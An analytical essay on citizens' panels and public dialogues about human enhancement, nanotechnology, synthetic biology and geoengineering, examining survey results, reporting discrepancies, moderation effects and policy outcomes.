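Organisers of lay panels rarely test what their panelists know. The National Citizens' Technology Forum, held in the United States in March 2008, is an exception. Its panelists answered the same questionnaire on facts and opinions before and after studying human enhancement, the use of nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and brain science to extend people's abilities.

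A 2003 law called for public discussion of nanotechnology through consensus conferences and other means, and the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, paid for the forum. Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008), who organised the forum, describe it in *National Citizens' Technology Forum*. They adapted the Danish format to a country too large for one panel. Six universities, from New Hampshire to California, each recruited a panel of 9 to 15 people, and 74 people finished. They all received a 61-page briefing, which a project manager from the Danish Board of Technology and a nanotechnology specialist from the Wilson Center had reviewed. Each panel met for a weekend at the start of the month and another at the end, when it wrote a report by consensus. In between, the six panels met online for nine two-hour sessions to choose questions and put them to five academics. Panelists who finished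 received $500.

According to the organisers' handbook, if ordinary people could not master the facts or the give-and-take of discussion, the case for including them in decisions must "fail on the grounds of public incompetence". The line appears in *Beyond Engagement Exercises* (Powell, Delborne and Colin, 2011), a study of the forum from the panelists' point of view.

Most of the technologies did not exist, so the briefing included six fictional scenes written like product announcements. Scientists had checked them for plausibility. In one, a brain chip loads information into people's heads while they sleep. Its owners need a magnetic cage around the head to sleep well, and nine months of classes to learn to think with the chip. In another, radio signals release drugs carried in prisoners' blood, causing dizziness at an inner boundary and death at the outermost one. The scenes gave panelists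 something definite to judge, but they also specified what each invention would be like to live with, so a panelist who rejected the chip because it caused insomnia might still have accepted one without that problem.

### Two measures of knowledge

The questionnaire had six multiple-choice factual questions, and panelists said how confident they were of each answer. Cobb (2011), in *Creating informed public opinion*, calculated two scores for the 71 people with complete answers. The first is the number of correct answers. The second also takes confidence into account. A correct answer gets two points if the panelist was very confident, one if less confident and none if it was a guess, and a confident wrong answer loses a point, so scores can range from −6 to 12.

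The average number of correct answers rose from 3.97 to 5.27, and the average score on the weighted scale rose from 3.72 to 8.96. Neither gain is likely to be due to chance, and Cobb considers the depth of learning impressive.

The second gain looks larger partly because the scale also measures confidence. Someone who answered the same four questions correctly both times, but went from fairly to very confident, would gain four points without learning any new answers. Confidence is worth measuring because a correct answer may be a guess, but the simple count is a better measure of how many facts the panelists learned. They already knew roughly two thirds of the answers when they started.

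Most of the questions were about definitions. Powell, Colin and colleagues (2010), in *Imagining Ordinary Citizens?*, give some results separately for Madison, Wisconsin, and for the other five sites. Outside Madison, the share who knew what a transhumanist is (someone who favours using technology to overcome human limits) rose from 56 to 85 per cent. Panelists who know this can follow the debate, but they may still not know how a brain implant could fail or which risks the experts dispute. The forum is therefore good evidence that lay people can quickly learn an unfamiliar field's vocabulary, but much weaker evidence that the panelists understood the technology.

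### Opinions of five imagined applications

Cobb also compared panelists' opinions of five possible applications. The remaining panelists in each row were neutral or had no opinion.

| Application | Support before | Support after | Opposition before | Opposition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implants that detect disease early | 89% | 89% | 1% | 3% |
| Bionic eyes that magnify and zoom | 32% | 29% | 14% | 36% |
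| Information sent to the brain during sleep | 37% | 26% | 27% | 40% |
| Drugs that stop prisoners escaping | 34% | 26% | 41% | 51% |
| Implants that send information from one brain to another | 31% | 11% | 30% | 51% |

Panelists supported the disease detector as much as before, but opposition to everything else grew, though the change for the prison drugs could be due to chance. Brain-to-brain implants lost almost two thirds of their supporters. Bionic eyes lost few, but many panelists who had been undecided came to oppose them. The survey question was about eyes with "extreme magnifying and zooming in abilities" and did not mention that the same device might restore sight to the blind. According to Cobb, respondents to opinion polls also prefer applications closely connected with health.

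The Danish panel whose report Novo Nordisk studied had drawn a similar line between medical and other uses. The disease detector was also the easiest of the five to judge. Nearly everyone has been ill or has watched a relative fall ill, so panelists could use that experience to decide whether an early warning would be worth having. They had no such experience to help them judge the value of receiving another person's thoughts.

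### Knowledge and opinion

Neither knowledge score explained what panelists thought about enhancement or how their opinions changed. Cobb reports this as a consistent result, although in his conclusion he says only that knowledge and opinions were "infrequently correlated". He suggests that the facts in the quiz may have had no logical bearing on the opinions in the survey, or that panelists may have formed their opinions for reasons other than facts. He thinks the first explanation is more likely.

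Both are probably true. Knowing the definition of nanoscience gives no one a reason to want or refuse a brain implant, so a link between that knowledge and panelists' opinions about enhancement would have been odd. Values also seem to have played a part. Hamlett and colleagues report that the share of panelists who wanted to avoid technologies that interfere with natural human development rose from 39 to 53 per cent, and a better grasp of nanotechnology would not by itself lead anyone to that view. The increase also casts some doubt on the Danish Board of Technology's assumption that panelists keep their basic values while their opinions change, though a single survey question is a crude way to measure a value.

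The panelists who knew most were neither the most nor the least favourable to enhancement. This counts against two popular theories, that people resist enhancement out of ignorance and that learning about a technology makes them wary of it. But Cobb did not publish the analysis, and he could easily have missed a modest relationship. By the end, most panelists' knowledge scores were close to the maximum, which left little difference between the well-informed and the rest. A study of 71 people also has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.33 or stronger, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

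### Did belief in the benefits rise or fall?

The organisers reported that the forum had made panelists less certain of the benefits. The share who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits would exceed the risks fell from 82 to 66 per cent. But in Cobb's article, the share who expected the benefits to exceed the risks doubled, from 23 to 46 per cent. The organisers' report, which Cobb also helped write, contains both pairs of figures.

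Cobb's percentages cover everyone who answered the question, 85 people before the forum and 68 after it. The share with no opinion fell from 55 to 3 per cent, the share who thought the risks were greater rose from 6 to 28 per cent, and the share who thought risks and benefits were equal rose from 16 to 23 per cent. Since only 45 per cent of panelists had an opinion at the start, 82 per cent cannot have given the optimistic answer to this question. The higher figures must come from a different question or leave some people out, but Hamlett and colleagues give neither the question's wording nor the number of people who answered it.

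Other figures in their report suggest that they left out the undecided. They write that 74 per cent of panelists initially thought insurers should pay for most enhancements. In Cobb's results for all panelists, 40 per cent chose insurers, 14 per cent chose individuals and 46 per cent were unsure. Without the unsure, the share for insurers is 40/54, or 74 per cent. The organisers also report that the share of panelists who were worried rose from 65 to 80 per cent, which agrees with the data in *Imagining Ordinary Citizens?* only if people with "no feelings" are left out. Among all panelists, about 43 per cent were worried before the forum and 79 per cent after it.

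Applying the same treatment to Cobb's question about risks and benefits has a large effect:

| People counted | Expected net benefit, before | Expected net benefit, after |
|---|---|---|
| All panelists | 23% | 46% |
| Panelists with any opinion | 51% | 47% |
| Panelists who thought one outweighed the other | 79% | 62% |
| Organisers' figure, base not stated | 82% | 66% |

The third row is close to the organisers' figures but does not match them. The phrase "at least somewhat certain" suggests a separate question about certainty, probably with the undecided left out again, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

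The two accounts are compatible. Before the forum, only a minority had taken a side, and among them optimists outnumbered pessimists by almost four to one. People who formed an opinion during the month split about evenly, so by the end there were more optimists than before, but they made up a smaller share of those who had taken a side.

More than half of the panelists arrived with no opinion on the question, but North Carolina State University's June 2008 press release, *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns*, gave 82 and 66 per cent as shares of "the participants". Readers would have concluded that most panelists arrived as optimists and that some changed their minds. The headline is correct that worry increased, but hope increased too. In data from Powell, Colin and colleagues, about two thirds of all panelists were at least a little hopeful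 before the forum, and almost all were afterwards.

### The test for group polarisation

Some critics of deliberation, notably the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argue that discussion pushes groups to extremes. When most members of a group lean one way, the others hear more arguments for that side and may also give in to social pressure, so the group moves further in the direction it already favoured. If this explained the changes of opinion in 2008, those changes would be poor evidence of considered judgment.

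Cobb looked for two signs of polarisation in each of the six panels. If a panel polarised, its average opinion would move further from the midpoint of the scale in the direction it already leaned, and the spread of opinions would narrow. He published results for three questions, each with a three-point scale.

| Question | Panels that moved further in their original direction | Panels whose spread narrowed |
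|---|---|---|
| Benefits compared with risks | 1 of 5 | 1 of 6 |
| Worry about enhancement | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Hope about enhancement | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The New Hampshire panel started exactly at the midpoint on risks and benefits, so it had no initial leaning. The counts are based on Cobb's averages and spreads, which do not always match his labels. For example, he labels New Hampshire's opinions on hope as having narrowed, though their spread grew from 0.4 to 0.5.

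Hope was the only measure that changed mostly as the critics would predict, and none of those changes was large enough to rule out chance. On risks and benefits, the only statistically significant change was in Colorado, where a slightly pessimistic panel became slightly optimistic. In most cases the spread of opinions stayed the same or widened, which is hard to reconcile with everyone adopting the majority view.

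Cobb's test is too weak to support his conclusion that social pressure can be ruled out. Between 6 and 14 people answered at each site, and one comparison in California rested on three people. The test also compares only people who gave an opinion both times, and those who arrived without one were probably the easiest to influence. As Cobb points out, panelists with no strong views about enhancement had little reason to pressure others. He thinks a panel on a subject such as stem cells might behave differently.

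More reassuringly, 81 per cent of panelists said in the final questionnaire that they personally endorsed almost every major point in their panel's report, and only 3 per cent objected to many of them. People who had merely given in to the majority could have said so then without facing the rest of the panel.

### What the six panels recommended

The reports overlapped a good deal. Hamlett and colleagues counted how many of the six made each recommendation:

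- All six were concerned about whether regulation would be effective. Some wanted a new agency, others a stronger Food and Drug Administration. All six also wanted better public information, including school lessons and more panels like their own.
- Five wanted fair access for the people who most needed the technology, treatment of disease ahead of enhancement, careful monitoring with international safety standards, and both public and private investment.
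- Four asked for a formal role for ethicists, protection of privacy, and attention to what health insurers would cover.
- Three raised military or terrorist uses, damage to the environment, and the right to refuse an enhancement.

Bal, who helped run the Atlanta site, says panelists worried that income, gender and race might limit access to treatments. One panel's report warned against both "excessive prudence" and "reckless adoption", according to *Panelists' Reports by State* (Hays, Robert and colleagues, 2013).

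Like the French panel of 1998, these panels mostly set conditions, which they could do without agreeing on whether any particular invention was desirable. None of their shared recommendations was a ban, even though 51 per cent of panelists ended up opposing brain-to-brain implants.

The agreement between panels is weaker evidence than it looks. All six had read the same briefing, questioned the same five experts and spent up to 18 hours online together, which made them more like one large panel that wrote six reports.

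### The panelists' own accounts

Powell, Delborne and Colin interviewed the 14 panelists in Madison but lost one recording. All 13 panelists whose answers survive said they had felt heard and comfortable at the weekend meetings, but only five said the same of the online sessions without reservation. Delborne had run the Madison meetings, so the panelists may have been polite about them.

In an earlier study, Delborne and colleagues found those sessions incoherent and unengaging, and panelists had little control over them. Only about a sixth of the panelists could type comments at any one time, while the others watched. Across the six sites, the share of panelists who preferred to meet in person rose from 33 to 70 per cent over the month.

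The most serious complaint was about how moderators handled environmental questions. In two of the online sessions, panelists made more than 40 comments on environmental, health and safety risks, such as what happens to nanoparticles in waste and whether factory workers might inhale them. The moderators repeatedly ruled these questions off topic, saying that the forum was about human enhancement and that most of the technologies did not exist yet. Panelists objected that hundreds of products containing nanomaterials were already on sale and that they could learn from those. A Native American panelist from Tempe asked how her people could refuse a technology that might pollute the land where they grew their medicines. She eventually wrote that she gave up trying to explain.

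The panelists were proposing a sensible way to judge technologies nobody had experienced, by starting from the most similar things people had experienced. The moderators had a difficult job, though, since a discussion of everything would have been useless. Only three of the six reports mentioned environmental damage, but given how the discussion was moderated, this is little evidence of how much panelists cared about it. One Madison panelist first accepted an expert's assurance that scientists were dealing with safety, then became more cautious after reading about it independently. That reading came too late to affect any session but the last.

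The weekend meetings were calm, but several panelists said they had kept strong opinions to themselves to avoid conflict or save time. One had noticed from other people's faces that they were upset but saying nothing. Cobb's questionnaire could not detect this kind of social pressure, because people who stay silent may keep their opinions while the rest of the group never hears their arguments.

Few of the panelists in Madison expected to influence policy. When asked whether their report would have an impact, one said yes, five said no, and the others were unsure or merely hopeful. Many thought of the forum as a research project in which they were the subjects. At all six sites, panelists became more confident in their own political competence but less convinced that officials would listen to them. Their doubt was reasonable, because no official had promised to respond. *The U.S. National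 Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement* mentions a briefing for interested members of Congress in March 2009 and an open letter that the Colorado panelists wrote to their representatives on their own initiative.

In *The National Citizens' Technology Forum*, Philbrick and Barandiaran (2009), who had both helped to run the Berkeley site, thought the forum had at least proved that a consensus conference could work across three time zones and suit American political habits. Organisers still spread American forums over several cities. In October 2026 ECAST's *Policy & Outcomes* announced that more than 225 people would discuss the future of American science in Boston, Charleston and Phoenix.

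### Who took part, and the missing control group

The panelists, who had volunteered for a month's work on an unfamiliar subject, were not typical Americans. Nine per cent were Republicans, compared with 27 per cent of the country, because few Republicans applied and attempts to recruit more failed. Almost a third had been to graduate school, compared with 9 per cent nationally. Fourteen said they worked for a business involved with the technology, although the handbook called for excluding such people.

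Education may have made the panels more favourable to enhancement. Madison had the best-educated panel, and 57 per cent of its members ended up expecting net benefits, compared with 43 per cent elsewhere. The effect of having so few Republicans is harder to guess. Dropouts probably distorted the results less. Of the 89 people selected, four never attended and another 12 did not complete the final questionnaire. The dropouts were disproportionately white, wealthy and highly educated, so the group that remained for Cobb's comparisons was somewhat more representative than the original one.

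The forum also had no control group. Some of the panelists' learning may have come from the news, conversations at home or having seen the questions before. Cobb himself doubts whether deliberation was necessary and suggests comparing it with cheaper methods. The obvious comparison would be with people who received the 61 pages but did not take part in the forum.

*Nanotechnology as an experiment in democracy* (Priest and Greenhalgh, 2011) offers a rough comparison. The study surveyed South Carolina residents four times between 2007 and 2009, starting with 76 people, without convening a forum. Those who stayed in the study had very stable opinions of nanotechnology. Opinions at the forum shifted within a month, so a general change in American opinion probably wasn't the cause. But the South Carolina study asked different questions, about nanotechnology as a whole, and its participants were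 not a random sample. It also cannot show whether the panelists changed their minds because of the briefing, the experts or one another.

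## Britain, 2005 to 2010: nanotechnology and synthetic biology dialogues

British organisers had already been holding discussions about nanotechnology with lay people for three years when the American panelists met to discuss human enhancement. The dispute over genetically modified crops was still fresh. Greenpeace's *Nanotechnology* (2005) complained that nobody had asked some of the questions that mattered to the public while those crops were being developed. The British dialogues that followed give a good idea of what those questions were. Participants discussed technical risks, but they kept returning to what a technology was for, who would profit from it and who would be in charge if something went wrong.

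### The NanoJury

NanoJury UK was Britain's first citizens' jury on nanotechnology. Doug Parr of Greenpeace was one of the people behind it, according to Jasber Singh's account of the process. Greenpeace ran it with a nanotechnology research centre at Cambridge University, the Guardian, and a centre for policy and ethics at Newcastle University. The 20 jurors met in Halifax over five weeks from 25 May 2005, according to a BBC report quoted in Azara Blog's *A nanotechnology citizens' jury is set up* (2005). Mohammed Alyas, a taxi driver on the jury, told an audience in London that the word "nano" had at first "meant nothing" to the jurors, but that after they had questioned witnesses, "we unpacked a lot of it" (openDemocracy).

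Alyas was one of four jurors who presented the jury's provisional recommendations that September, each choosing one to talk about. The *Report on the Presentation of the Provisional Recommendations of NanoJury UK* (2005) lists their choices as health technologies without discrimination, effective communication, technology that brought jobs, and proper regulation of nanoparticles. Only the last is mainly about physical risk, while jobs and discrimination are about who benefits. The jury also wanted labels and safety tests but, as the Foresight Institute noted, did not endorse a ban. According to Greenpeace, a majority asked for more citizens' juries as the technology developed, with non-experts helping to decide when to hold them.

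Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon called the recommendations balanced and thought they should reassure scientists and companies who feared that the public would talk only about dangers. Few newspapers covered the verdict. Soft Machines' *Nanojury UK* attributes this partly to the Guardian's sponsorship, which put off rival papers, but suggests that a different verdict would probably have received much more attention.

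### What urgent need does to perceived risk

*Deliberating the risks of nanotechnologies for energy and health applications* (Pidgeon, Harthorn and colleagues, 2009) compared parallel workshops in Britain and the United States. Participants in both countries viewed energy uses more favourably than health uses. Harthorn said in a UC Santa Barbara statement that people who saw an urgent need for new energy technologies also saw large benefits and smaller risks, "regardless of what materials, processes, or environmental risks are associated".

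An urgent need is a good reason to accept more risk, because refusing a safe technology does more harm when the need is urgent. But urgency doesn't make a nanoparticle less toxic. Participants were reasoning well if they meant that they would tolerate the risk for the sake of cleaner energy, but they were mistaken if they believed that the particles were safer in a solar panel than in a medicine because the world needs solar panels. A lay panel that turns a question about risk into one about purpose can easily go from accepting a risk to believing that it is smaller.

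### DEEPEN and its five stories

DEEPEN was a research project on the sources of people's reactions to nanotechnology, funded by the European Commission from 2006 to 2009. Its researchers convened six groups of six to eight people in Britain and four groups in Portugal. They chose members for each group who had something in common. The British groups included churchgoers, students active on environmental and social justice, women who used organic products and alternative therapies, and men who were confident supporters of technology.

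Each group met for an evening discussion, then joined another group on a Saturday. That morning, each group picked the concern about the future that it found most pressing and turned it into a performance or presentation, using methods developed by the Brazilian dramatist Augusto Boal. In the afternoon the groups performed for each other and discussed what could be changed.

Davies, Macnaghten and colleagues (2009), in *Reconfiguring Responsibility*, found five familiar stories behind the participants' responses in both countries:

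- "Be careful what you wish for": people who get exactly what they want may regret it.
- "Opening Pandora's box": people who meddle with things they should leave alone release harms they cannot take back.
- "Messing with nature": technology crosses boundaries that deserve respect, such as the one between living and non-living things.
- "Kept in the dark": ordinary people are powerless, and nobody tells them what is going on.
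- "The rich get richer and the poor get poorer": whatever the promises, the benefits go to those who already have money and power.

Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a philosopher who wrote a paper for the project, thought the first three were one ancient story about desire, evil and the sacred. He grouped the other two as a modern story about alienation and exploitation, in which evil is purely human. His division is useful because the modern claims are much easier to check than the claim that a boundary is sacred, which nobody can investigate. A journalist can find out, for example, whether a company hid its test results or who owns a patent.

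Davies and colleagues conclude that lay people reject the idea that technical progress inevitably makes society better. Ten small groups are weak support for a claim about European publics, especially since the researchers chose the groups for their interests and commitments. A church group could be expected to worry about nature and a social justice group about the poor.

The method probably mattered too. In March 2009 the Portuguese team held a deliberative forum in Coimbra, which recommended certification of products, better training for journalists and lessons on nanotechnology in schools. DEEPEN intended its forums for experts and officials as well as citizens, so the participants may have been quite different. But people are likely to express their concerns more dramatically when they have to act out their most pressing worry than when they have to write recommendations.

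### The Synthetic Biology Dialogue of 2010

Synthetic biologists use engineering methods to design new biological parts and systems, or redesign existing ones, to make products such as drugs and fuels. In 2009 two public funders of synthetic biology commissioned a public dialogue about it, with support from Sciencewise, a government programme. One was the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). The other, the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC), had also paid for the consensus conference of 1994.

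The research company TNS-BMRB ran the dialogue and began by interviewing 41 scientists, regulators, campaigners and others with a professional interest. The interviewers asked whether public opposition might change the course of synthetic biology, as it had with genetic modification (TNS-BMRB, *Synthetic Biology Topic Guides*, 2010), so the sponsors evidently had this possibility in mind.

TNS-BMRB then recruited 160 members of the public, 40 each in London, North Wales, Newcastle and Edinburgh. It set quotas for sex, age, social class, faith and children at home, and chose one group in each place for its attitudes to the environment or its involvement in the community. The three workshops took place early in 2010. Attendance fell from 152 at the first to 129 at the last, and people who came to all three received £220. The table summarises the programme in TNS-BMRB's *Synthetic Biology Public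 Dialogues* (2010).

| Workshop | Subject | Briefing material |
|---|---|---|
| First (an evening) | Science in general, especially medicine and farming; synthetic biology in the last half hour | Newspaper cuttings; a handout on synthetic biology |
| Second (a day) | Hopes and fears, funding, regulation | Talks by a scientist and a social scientist; actors playing four viewpoints; scientists' video diaries |
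| Third (a day) | Three of four uses: medicine, fuel, cleaning up pollution, crops | Films; cards on current research, alternatives, regulation, ethics and possible futures |

Actors played a scientist, a social scientist, a campaigner and someone from industry, using scripts that TNS-BMRB had based on its interviews. Video diaries showed researchers at work. In their independent evaluation, *Synthetic biology dialogue*, Grant and Williams (2010) found that the diaries had a strong impact.

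### The participants' questions

After the first workshop, participants talked about synthetic biology with friends and family and thought about what researchers most needed to consider. TNS-BMRB's *Synthetic Biology Dialogue* (2010), the main report, condenses their answers into five questions for researchers:

1. What is the purpose?
2. Why do you want to do it?
3. What are you going to gain from it?
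4. What else is it going to do?
5. How do you know you are right?

Only the fourth question is directly about side effects. The first three are about the aims and interests of researchers, and the last is about how far to believe them.

Participants worried that enthusiasm and career pressure would make academic scientists overlook things, though most did not suspect them of greed or malice. "The word 'passion' scares me," one participant said, "because I think people just go ahead". The video diaries added to these worries. Participants were surprised to learn how many researchers were on short contracts, and thought that the pressure to publish might tempt them to play down negative results. Some of the laboratories looked so disorganised that it seemed a safety breach could easily happen.

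Participants who were discussing safety often moved on to trust and control. A man over 55 said that people have to take experts' word that a car or an appliance is safe, until the manufacturer recalls it, and asked, "do the experts know what's happening?" A young woman asked, "How can I stop a whole team of scientists doing something?" Another man over 55 was prepared to trust people until money was involved, and then wanted to know "who is going to get the profit out of it?"

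Participants nevertheless gave conditional approval, and nobody called for a moratorium. About four in five of those who voted on medical uses found them morally acceptable and useful, and thought they should be encouraged. Participants supported making fuel from farm waste, but not if it took land away from food. They were most cautious about releasing engineered microbes into the environment. Some thought the government was spending too little on the field, given how much the field's supporters promised.

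### What the research councils changed

Participants doubted that the councils would listen. "If we say we don't like it are they going to change it?" one woman asked. The two councils' chief executives replied in a joint letter (BBSRC and EPSRC, 2010). *Synthetic Biology Dialogue* (BBSRC and EPSRC, 2013) describes what the councils did next.

| Participants' request | Councils' promise, November 2010 | Action reported in 2013 |
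|---|---|---|
| Judge ethical and social issues together with the science when awarding grants | Review how the councils monitor these issues | BBSRC applicants consider them when they apply, instead of later |
| Give the public a say in funding | Explore public input into the demands on applicants; perhaps convene citizens' panels before committing money | BBSRC found public input into its new ethics procedures impractical; it held dialogues on bioenergy and one of its strategic priorities |
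| Help researchers think about motives and consequences | Training, and a way to assess new technologies early | A BBSRC course that includes the five questions; an EPSRC strategy for "responsible innovation" |
| Make regulation keep up with the science | Raise it with the government's chief scientific adviser | An exchange of letters with the adviser |

In their follow-up evaluation, *Synthetic biology dialogue*, Grant and Gardiner (2011) credit the dialogue with some of these changes but point out that EPSRC's work on responsible innovation was already under way. One stakeholder they interviewed said, "I can't think of a single policy that has changed because of it", but thought it might have an effect in the long run. Another put the dialogue's cost at over £400,000.

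The councils did most to meet the easiest request, which was to make researchers reflect on their work, and much less to give outsiders any control over that work. Participants had complained that the application process reduced complicated questions to filling in boxes, and a form that raises ethics earlier only partly answers that complaint. It is also hard to know whether the reflection changed anything. Pansera, Owen and colleagues, in *Embedding responsible innovation within synthetic biology research*, describe a research centre that struggled to show what effect such efforts had on scientists' everyday practice. The University of Cambridge's *Engineering biology and the public* still quotes the five questions.

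### Why character and incentives are evidence

A toxicologist might feel that participants who asked about scientists' motives were changing the subject. But there is a good argument for asking:

1. Nobody can foresee all the effects of a new technology.
2. How much harm an unforeseen effect does depends partly on whether the people in charge look for it, admit it and act on it.
3. Their motives, incentives and past conduct are evidence of whether they will.
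4. So someone who cannot predict the effects can still learn something about the danger by examining the people in charge.

Suppose a technology has a probability *u* of producing a dangerous surprise, and the institution in charge has a probability *c* of catching and correcting it in time. The probability of lasting harm is then *u*(1 − *c*). If *u* is 20 per cent, the probability of lasting harm is 5 per cent under an institution with a *c* of 75 per cent, and 15 per cent under one with a *c* of 25 per cent. Someone who would refuse anything with more than a 10 per cent chance of lasting harm should accept the same technology from the first institution but not from the second.

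Lay people can say little about *u*, and with a new technology experts may not do much better. But lay people do know something relevant to *c*. Most have had an employer, and many have seen targets and insecure contracts make people less willing to report problems. Participants who had never lived with synthetic organisms could draw on plenty of experience of organisations that made mistakes, which is one way people can sensibly judge an unfamiliar technology.

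The argument has limits, because when an effect is irreversible, like the spread of an engineered microbe, *c* is close to zero however honest the people in charge may be. Participants seem to have understood this, since they worried more about releasing engineered organisms than about using them in closed factories. One man's objection concerned biology rather than the scientists' motives. He doubted assurances that engineered bacteria would die outside a controlled environment, because "the very nature of bacteria is they evolve".

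Character can also be hard to judge from what a dialogue provides. Participants saw the scientists' working lives in a film of about ten minutes, which TNS-BMRB had compiled from several diaries. They also came to see social scientists as much more objective than scientists. But the organisers had asked the social scientists to talk about ethical and social issues, and a speaker who dwells on drawbacks may sound more objective than an enthusiast, whether or not the drawbacks are real.

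### Ready-made stories

Another objection is that participants were applying stories they already had, without judging the particular technology under discussion. People who apply the story of "Pandora's box" to every technology will say much the same about all of them, and sponsors will learn nothing specific to synthetic biology. TNS-BMRB's findings give this objection some support. When participants discussed medicine and food in the first workshop, the themes included motives, winners and losers, and a lack of openness about problems. All of these came up again in the discussion of synthetic biology.

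Davies and colleagues reply that policymakers should not dismiss the stories as irrational, since they reflect real experiences such as thalidomide and the Bhopal disaster. This is partly right, because it makes sense to discount officials' assurances if earlier ones have often been false. But people remember disasters better than the many products that did no harm, so the stories probably make failure seem more common than it is.

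A better reply is that participants drew distinctions that the stories could not have supplied. They were more comfortable with microbes that make a drug in a factory than with engineered devices inside the body, and with redesigned parts than with whole new organisms. They also disagreed with one another. When one participant was scared by the idea that the market would lead industry, another asked, "Doesn't it need the money to invest, to develop it?" Another said that "without taking the risks we would not be where we are today". Some thought that people would still be "living in caves" if nobody had tried new things, although Davies and colleagues say that lay people reject this story of progress.

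### Leading questions

The objection that the organisers supplied the themes themselves is harder to answer. In the first workshop, before anyone had mentioned synthetic biology, the moderators asked who was driving changes in medicine and farming and wrote the answers on blue notes. After introducing synthetic biology, they asked what people wanted to know, but then prompted them with a list that included "who is driving the research" and "funding and commercialisation". TNS-BMRB later reported that who was driving the field had been "a big topic of debate". At the second workshop, participants voted on whether science was "all about money", and after the actor playing a scientist performed, the moderators could ask, "Is he hyping the benefits?"

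The similarity between the dialogue and DEEPEN is also weaker evidence than it looks. Phil Macnaghten and Matthew Kearnes of Durham University helped to write the DEEPEN report, and TNS-BMRB thanks both for their input to the dialogue. Macnaghten and another professor then carried out the research councils' study of responsible innovation. The three projects may have reached similar conclusions partly because some of the same people worked on them.

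On the other hand, the moderators' prompts were not all critical of the technology. Some were about whether there was too much red tape and whether caution might hold back development. The script for the first workshop contained no question about how scientists know they are right, yet this became one of the five questions. Eight participants met again to check the findings, though Grant and Williams note that this was a small number. Panels run by other organisers had raised similar concerns. The British panel of 1994 asked why anybody needed plant biotechnology, and the NanoJury wanted jobs and fair access to health care.

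People probably care about motives and benefits without prompting, but it is less certain how much they care about these compared with toxicity or accidents. TNS-BMRB used the same script for the first workshop in all four places, so no group had moderators who started with safety and left participants to bring up the scientists' motives themselves.

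## Geoengineering: judging a research trial and a changed climate

Geoengineering is the deliberate, large-scale alteration of the Earth's climate to counteract global warming. A person who approves a small, harmless test of it may be helping to change the climate for everyone. Nanotechnology and synthetic biology posed this kind of problem only mildly.

Lay people have argued most about stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft, or a pipe held up by a balloon, would release sulphur compounds about 20 kilometres up, where fine particles would reflect a little sunlight back into space. Particles from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the world in the same way, by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. Injected particles would also soon fall out of the air, so somebody would have to keep replacing them. They would not remove any carbon dioxide or stop the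 oceans from becoming more acidic. If the injections ended, the climate would return within one or two decades to roughly where it would have been without them, according to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2026). If the injections had been cooling the world a lot, such rapid warming would probably do serious damage.

### Experiment Earth?, 2010

The Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) commissioned the first public dialogue on geoengineering, held in Britain in 2010, to help decide what research to fund. Ipsos' *Experiment Earth?* (2010) describes how 85 people in Cardiff, Birmingham and Cornwall met for two full days, a week apart, to discuss nine technologies with scientists and ethicists. Five would remove carbon dioxide from the air and four would reflect sunlight. The table gives the share of participants who supported each of six of these technologies.

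| Technology | Type | After first day | After second day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting forests | Removes carbon dioxide | 93% | 91% |
| Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air | Removes carbon dioxide | 61% | 82% |
| Fertilising the ocean with iron | Removes carbon dioxide | 31% | 18% |
| Whitening clouds with sea spray | Reflects sunlight | 40% | 41% |
| Sulphate particles in the stratosphere | Reflects sunlight | 21% | 28% |
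| Mirrors in space | Reflects sunlight | 13% | 13% |

Only the change for air capture was statistically significant. Participants disliked the reflecting methods mainly because they leave carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. That is a sensible objection to relying on these methods, but they could still be worth having as a temporary measure. Some participants never understood that the methods were not supposed to remove carbon dioxide.

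The participants cautiously supported research, provided that it went in small steps and that scientists could control and reverse the effects. They did not recommend large field trials of any technology. Some worried that NERC would cite their views in support of research into technologies they opposed. The group was probably more favourable to geoengineering than the country as a whole, because its members were more concerned about climate change and the participants who doubted climate change were less favourable. In the group, 87 per cent were concerned, compared with 71 per cent in a national survey that year.

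### The SPICE balloon

In 2010 the British research councils also commissioned SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a project to study whether and how to inject particles. Its engineers were studying a 20-kilometre pipe held up by a giant helium balloon. They proposed to test a one-kilometre version outdoors by pumping fresh water up it, mainly to see how the pipe and balloon moved in the wind.

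The test posed no major risk to people or the environment, but campaign groups from several countries wrote to the responsible minister to oppose it. They argued that it would suggest Britain was "not negotiating in good faith to reduce emissions". The councils held back the money for the test until a panel had reviewed it against five criteria. The SPICE team had to:

1. identify the risks and show that it could manage them;
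2. comply with the relevant regulations;
3. plan how to explain the project to the public;
4. describe the technology's possible uses and effects, and keep them under review;
5. find out what the public and interested organisations thought.

*Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013) reports the workshops that dealt with the public half of the fifth criterion. The researchers recruited 32 people in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham without mentioning geoengineering. On the first day the participants discussed climate change and four kinds of geoengineering, including stratospheric aerosols. In a further half-day session they learned about the balloon test, wrote questions and put them to one of the project's engineers.

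Almost all participants were willing to let the test go ahead, but very few were comfortable with using stratospheric aerosols. They wanted the test to be safe and the team to be open about it. They also wanted the councils to give ethics and governance as much weight as engineering, and governments to start work on international rules. One participant thought the test might waste money because "you don't know whether you're actually going to use it".

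The organisers of the SPICE workshops had learned from Experiment Earth?, where facilitators reassured some participants by telling them that sulphate particles would mimic a volcano. The SPICE organisers avoided comparisons with nature, and their participants called the reflecting methods "very unnatural". "Natural" is evidently too flexible a word to guide a research council, since the same particles can seem natural or unnatural depending on whether people picture a volcano or a hose releasing them.

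The workshops fed into a decision more directly than most lay panels have. In June 2011 the review panel accepted that they had met the part of the fifth criterion that concerned the public. It found that the team had not met all the other criteria, and asked the team to consult interested organisations, plan its communication with people near the site and keep the wider ethical questions under review.

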